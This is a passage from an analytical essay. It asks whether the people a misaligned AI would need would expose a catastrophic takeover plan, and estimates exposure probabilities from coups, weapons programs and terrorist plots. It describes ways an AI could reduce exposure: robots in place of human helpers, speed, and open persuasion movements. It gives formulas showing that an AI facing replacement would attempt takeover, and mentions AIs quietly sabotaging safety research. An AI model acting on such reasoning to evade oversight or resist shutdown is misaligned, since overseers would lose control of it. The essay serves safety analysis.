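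The European directive has the widest coverage. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if they were mistaken, which helps a worker with incomplete information. But it applies only to breaches of certain areas of EU law, and a gig worker would have trouble judging whether an odd request from an unknown client involved such a breach.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from firing and other retaliation at work. That protection is vital for an engineer at an AI company, but less so for someone who spent an afternoon on a $25 errand. The errand worker is more likely to fear prosecution, and none of these laws gives immunity to a helper who has already broken the law. The worker is also likely to be unsure whether the job is worth reporting. A single, well-advertised contact that accepted vague suspicions, like the Ukrainian security service's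 chatbot for people approached by Russian recruiters, would probably help more.

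## How much human labor a catastrophic plan would need

A well-advertised place to report strange jobs is useful only if the plan needs someone who might use it. The first premise of the tripwire argument, that causing a catastrophe would require many people, has the least direct evidence. No AI has carried out such a plan, so the best guides are the staffing of large human projects and some arithmetic.

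### People, hours and visible acts

The amount of labor a plan needs could mean the number of people involved, the hours they work, or the number of things they do that an outsider could notice. One of these can be high while another is low. A job of 2,000 hours might keep one person busy for a year or 50 people for a week. It might produce only paperwork, or it might involve a hundred deliveries to the same address.

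The simple formula is based on the number of people involved, but in the records that number matters surprisingly little. Larger American terrorist plots succeeded more often than small ones, though arsonists may explain that, and workplace frauds with more participants lasted at least as long as those with fewer. There is slightly better evidence that time matters, since plots with longer preparation tended to succeed less often. But preparation was measured in calendar time, and hardly anyone records the hours plotters put in.

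Success declines most steeply with visible acts. In Jensen and colleagues' model, threats and attempts to recruit were associated with much lower odds of success, while odd behavior alone made almost no difference. However, police who are already watching a group also record more of what it does.

So exposure probably depends most on how often someone sees or hears something they can recognize as wrong. The number of people involved is only a rough proxy for that, but it is still useful because each person a plotter approaches creates at least one such occasion, and because historians publish these numbers.

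### What large undertakings have needed

Coups are a useful comparison because they are illegal, dangerous and impossible to carry out alone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) notes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers and sometimes about a thousand, which gives the rough range in this table. The other figures come from cases in earlier sections.

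| Undertaking | People who took part | People who knew the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | About 129,000 | Perhaps 1,000 knew it had to do with atoms |
| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 | Unknown |
| Coup by a few battalions | Roughly 1,000 to 3,000 | Often far fewer until the day itself |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Two women and four suspected organizers | Disputed for the two women |

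Tom Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough for a coup if the other soldiers can't tell what their colleagues think. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, the host objects that someone with a third of the army should lose to someone with two-thirds. Davidson answers with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side without a bloodbath, so plotters need to convince the rest of the army that they have already won.

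The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, disputes this. It points to one of Singh's own examples, a coup that failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The reviewer concludes that loyalty mattered more there than messaging. The example fits the tripwire argument, since people inside an organization stopped a plan once they could see it.

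Coups are nevertheless evidence that a plan can involve a thousand people without being given away. In the 1970s there were about a dozen attempts a year and roughly half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. Most soldiers in a coup, though, are used to following orders and have only a few hours to object, whereas a plan that took months would give participants much longer. Coups are also rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The expectation that people will refuse to take part is the main protection there, and it can prevent coups without anyone exposing a plot.

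The weapons programs suggest that replacing experts with AI would not greatly reduce the number of people a plan needs. Most people on the Manhattan Project built or operated its plants, so an AI that did all the physics would have replaced only a small part of the workforce. But governments built those programs to supply armies, and a group with a smaller aim would need fewer people. Most of the terrorist plots in START's data involved three people or fewer.

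These cases involve anywhere from a handful of people to more than 100,000, and none closely resembles an AI's plan, so any single estimate of the labor a catastrophe would take is a guess.

### The chance of exposure at different sizes

The table below applies the simple formula to plans of different sizes. Each rate is the chance that a single helper exposes the plan at any point during it.

| Helpers | 0.1% each | 1% each | 5% each |
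|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Helpers needed for a 50% chance | 693 | 69 | 14 |

For knowing accomplices, exposure rates between 1% and 5% seem plausible. The cartel figures gave about 1.4% per person per year, based on a guess that ten people knew enough to expose each cartel. Terrorist plots allow another rough estimate. Police foiled 63.8% of the mass-casualty plots in Jensen and colleagues' data, and tips from members may account for about 13% of the foiled plots that had more than one member. If police foil group plots at the same rate as others, members exposed about 8% of all group plots. If each group had three members, a little under 3% of members exposed their plot.

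Those people had chosen to join a violent group, so the rate could well be higher among people who had just learned that their job was part of a catastrophic plan.

The plausible rates for unwitting helpers are lower and much less certain. At the reporting rate from the sensory deprivation study, they are about 0.9% if one helper in ten notices a problem and 0.09% if one in a hundred does. These rates roughly match the first two columns of the table, but only if somebody investigates every report. If only a quarter are investigated, a 50% chance of exposure takes between 300 and 3,000 helpers. It could take even more if the jobs look completely ordinary.

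A real plan might use both kinds of helper. If ten accomplices each have a 3% chance of exposing the plan and 200 unwitting helpers each have a 0.1% chance, the overall chance of exposure is 40%. It would be 26% with the accomplices alone and 18% with the unwitting helpers alone. The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on whether a plan needs any accomplices, which a total headcount doesn't show.

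The highest figures in the table are the least reliable, because helpers who see the same kind of job tend to react alike. This hardly affects the figures for five helpers, so the table is more reliable for small plans, which offer little protection, than for large ones.

### Replacing people with machines

Forethought is mainly worried about human leaders who use AI to seize power, but its argument applies to a misaligned AI too. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems and robots could do all those jobs, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent. Davidson and colleagues mostly accept that the tripwire argument holds today. Building a serious military force takes so many people, for so long, that they consider secrecy "virtually impossible". They expect this to change when machines can do both the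 design and the manufacturing.

As of late 2026, automation has advanced much further in design than in manufacturing. AI does a large share of the programming and planning that used to require skilled staff. Some factories and laboratories can run for long stretches with nobody on the floor, but people usually still bring in materials, repair the machines and handle unexpected problems. An automated laboratory also usually belongs to a company or university that has its own staff and records what the machines do.

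Robots are probably not too expensive for this purpose. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in early 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. Even $18 is close to what many people earn for manual work, and a plotter would presumably pay more for a worker that couldn't reveal the plan. But robots can't yet do everything a person can, and Davidson and colleagues say that this will take significant technical progress.

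Robots could make exposure less likely even if they replaced only some of the people a plan needs. If they did nine-tenths of the work in a plan that would otherwise need 500 people, 50 people would remain. If each person independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 99% to 39%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would fall from 39% to 5%.

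That calculation assumes that the last 50 people are no more likely to speak up than the first 450, which seems doubtful. The hardest jobs to automate include repairing unfamiliar equipment and fixing unexpected problems, and people who do this work see more than someone who unloads boxes. If each of the remaining 50 had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the overall chance of exposure would be 92%. Teaching warning signs to the engineers who install and maintain robots would therefore be especially useful.

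Replacing workers with machines also leaves most of the visible activity in place. A factory without workers still needs a building, electricity and a steady supply of parts, and the people who provide these can ask what it makes. Forethought recommends judging such factories by what they could produce, whatever their owners say they are for. If a drone factory could quickly switch to making weapons, governments should oversee it as a possible weapons factory. An inspector can assess what a factory could produce without help from an insider.

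The machines might report the plan or refuse to help with it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to assist with coups, and want armies to buy from several suppliers so that one compromised system can't control everything. But the models that Köbis and colleagues tested carried out dishonest instructions far more often than people did. If every robot ran on copies of the same misaligned AI, none of them would act as an independent check on the plan.

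This reply seems premature for 2026 but right about the future. A plan that needs a lot of physical work still needs people, but fewer are likely to be needed over time. The table shows that the protection they provide could weaken long before their number reaches zero.

### Support that needs no secrecy

An AI might also try to win people over in public. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI that can influence what people believe but can't take control of physical systems without a serious risk of being noticed and shut down. The essay argues that such an AI would first build a broad popular movement to make shutting it down politically difficult. Followers' motives would range from sincere belief to opportunism. In effect, the essay accepts that the risk of exposure would deter the AI from a secret plan and argues that it would choose an open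 one.

People sometimes support a seizure of power openly, in which case there is no secret support to expose. In Niger, members of a coalition called M62 rallied for the July 2023 coup, and their rallies were larger than the earlier protests demanding the president's return, according to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*.

The tripwire argument would not apply if people understood what an AI wanted and lawfully gave it power. This is close to MIRI's objection that humans will hand over control willingly. Society would have to rely on voters, courts and public argument instead.

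An AI-led public movement with a hidden purpose would be more worrying. Its followers would be unwitting helpers too, but more loyal than someone paid $25 to run an errand, so they might be slower to report anything strange. A human leader with a secret aim usually has a few deputies who know about it and could talk, but an AI might have none. In that case, only the AI's developers or outside testers would have a good chance of discovering its real aim, by studying the system itself.

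But publicity also attracts scrutiny, as it did for Aum Shinrikyo, though the police acted too late. A harmful plan would still need somebody to do the harmful part, and supporters who joined because they liked the AI's promises might object when they saw what it asked them to do.

The essay describes the scenario as very uncertain. The scenario depends on AI staying for a long time at a level where it can persuade people but not overpower them, and on one AI being far ahead of the others. It also assumes that the people best placed to stop the movement don't do so early on, perhaps because they profit from it. The first condition seems doubtful given how quickly AI has progressed.

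### Finishing before anyone reacts

A report can also come too late. If a plan takes ten weeks and has 100 helpers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it at some random point in that time, the chance of at least one report is 63%. But if the authorities need four weeks to act on a report, only reports from the first six weeks can stop the plan, and the chance of getting one falls to 45%. If the plan takes five weeks and each helper still has a 1% chance of reporting it, only reports from the first week can stop it, and the chance falls to 18%.

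Delays can be far longer than this, as with the complaints about Madoff, or much shorter, as with AISI's response to its runaway agents. If the authorities in the ten-week example could act within two days, their chance of stopping the plan would rise to 62%, almost as high as if they acted instantly. This large gain wouldn't require anyone to be more observant.

An AI can think and write much faster than people, but its helpers can't travel or carry things any faster. Deliveries take days, and landlords want to meet tenants. Speeding up the physical work generally means having more people do it at once. The 2,000-hour job from earlier needs one person if it can take a year, but 50 if it has to be done in a week. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of at least one report rises from 1% to 39%, although with only a week to act, many of those reports would come too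 late.

Speed is therefore strongest as a reply for plans that need few people or little preparation, where the tripwire argument was already weakest. It would become a much stronger reply if robots could do the physical work, because an AI could then add workers without adding people who might expose the plan.

### When the risk of exposure deters

The risk that recruits would expose a plan could also deter an AI from starting it. A good alarm deters burglars in the same way, and most of the burglaries it prevents never appear in any record. The closest thing to a theory of this deterrence for AI is *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

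Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs its options roughly as a rational person would. Whether it tries to take power depends on how good its best peaceful alternative is, how much it would value success, how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has only an even chance of getting away with it. She probably won't try if she likes her job and dreads prison, and she might also think that stealing is wrong.

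This can be put into a formula. Let B be the value to the AI of its best peaceful alternative, S the value of success after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path there, and F the value of failure. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is higher than

(B − F) / (S − F)

In the following examples, which use invented values, success is always worth 100.

| The AI's situation | B | F | Chance of success needed |
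|---|---|---|---|
| It gets some of what it wants by cooperating | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| The same, but it would find failure terrible | 20 | −100 | 60% |
| Its developer will soon replace it | 1 | 0 | 1% |

Suppose a plan would have an 80% chance of success if its human helpers never exposed it. All three AIs would try it. If there were also a 63% chance that a helper would expose the plan and somebody would stop it, the chance of success would drop to about 30%. That would deter the AI that finds failure terrible, but not the other two. The AI facing replacement would go ahead even if exposure were very likely, because it expects to be replaced anyway.

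*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about misaligned AIs that people might shut down. In its model, such an AI will almost always prefer to confront humans at some point, unless it would lose more than a certain amount by doing so. That amount depends on how likely a shutdown is and how much the AI cares about the future.

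Suppose an AI receives one unit of something it values each year, and values each year at 90% of the year before. With no risk of shutdown, its future is worth 10 units to it. With a 10% risk of shutdown each year, its future is worth about 5.3 units, and with a 50% risk, about 1.8. To remove the risk for certain, the AI would give up as much as 4.7 units if the risk were 10%, and 8.2 if it were 50%. So the more an AI expects humans to shut it down anyway, the more it must stand to lose from exposure before it is deterred.

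An AI facing replacement might not attempt a takeover. *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses early misaligned AIs that have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Redwood describes a fictional AI in 2028 that finds several security holes but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. Such an AI might instead do subtly bad safety research, hoping that a later AI with similar goals will succeed. It would need no human intermediaries for this, so the threat of exposure by them would not deter it.

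Deterrence also fails when an AI is nearly certain to succeed. Carlsmith argues that much of the traditional case for expecting AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could win easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and even less to worry about what people might report if some of those ways didn't require people. The risk that people will report a plan can therefore deter only an AI that needs human help for every realistic option and knows that people might speak up.

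Giving the AI more to lose can strengthen deterrence. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a fairly safe small reward to a risky enormous one, and then paying them to cooperate. In its main example, an AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

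If the same AI had a 60% chance of success, no payment would be enough, because it would think rebellion more likely than cooperation to get it what it wants. But if the rebellion needed human helpers, and there was a 25% chance that one of them would expose it in time, the AI's chance of success would fall to 45%, and an offer of about $214 would be enough. Even a fairly modest risk of exposure could therefore make the AI willing to cooperate for very little money, provided that the training works and the AI believes the offer.
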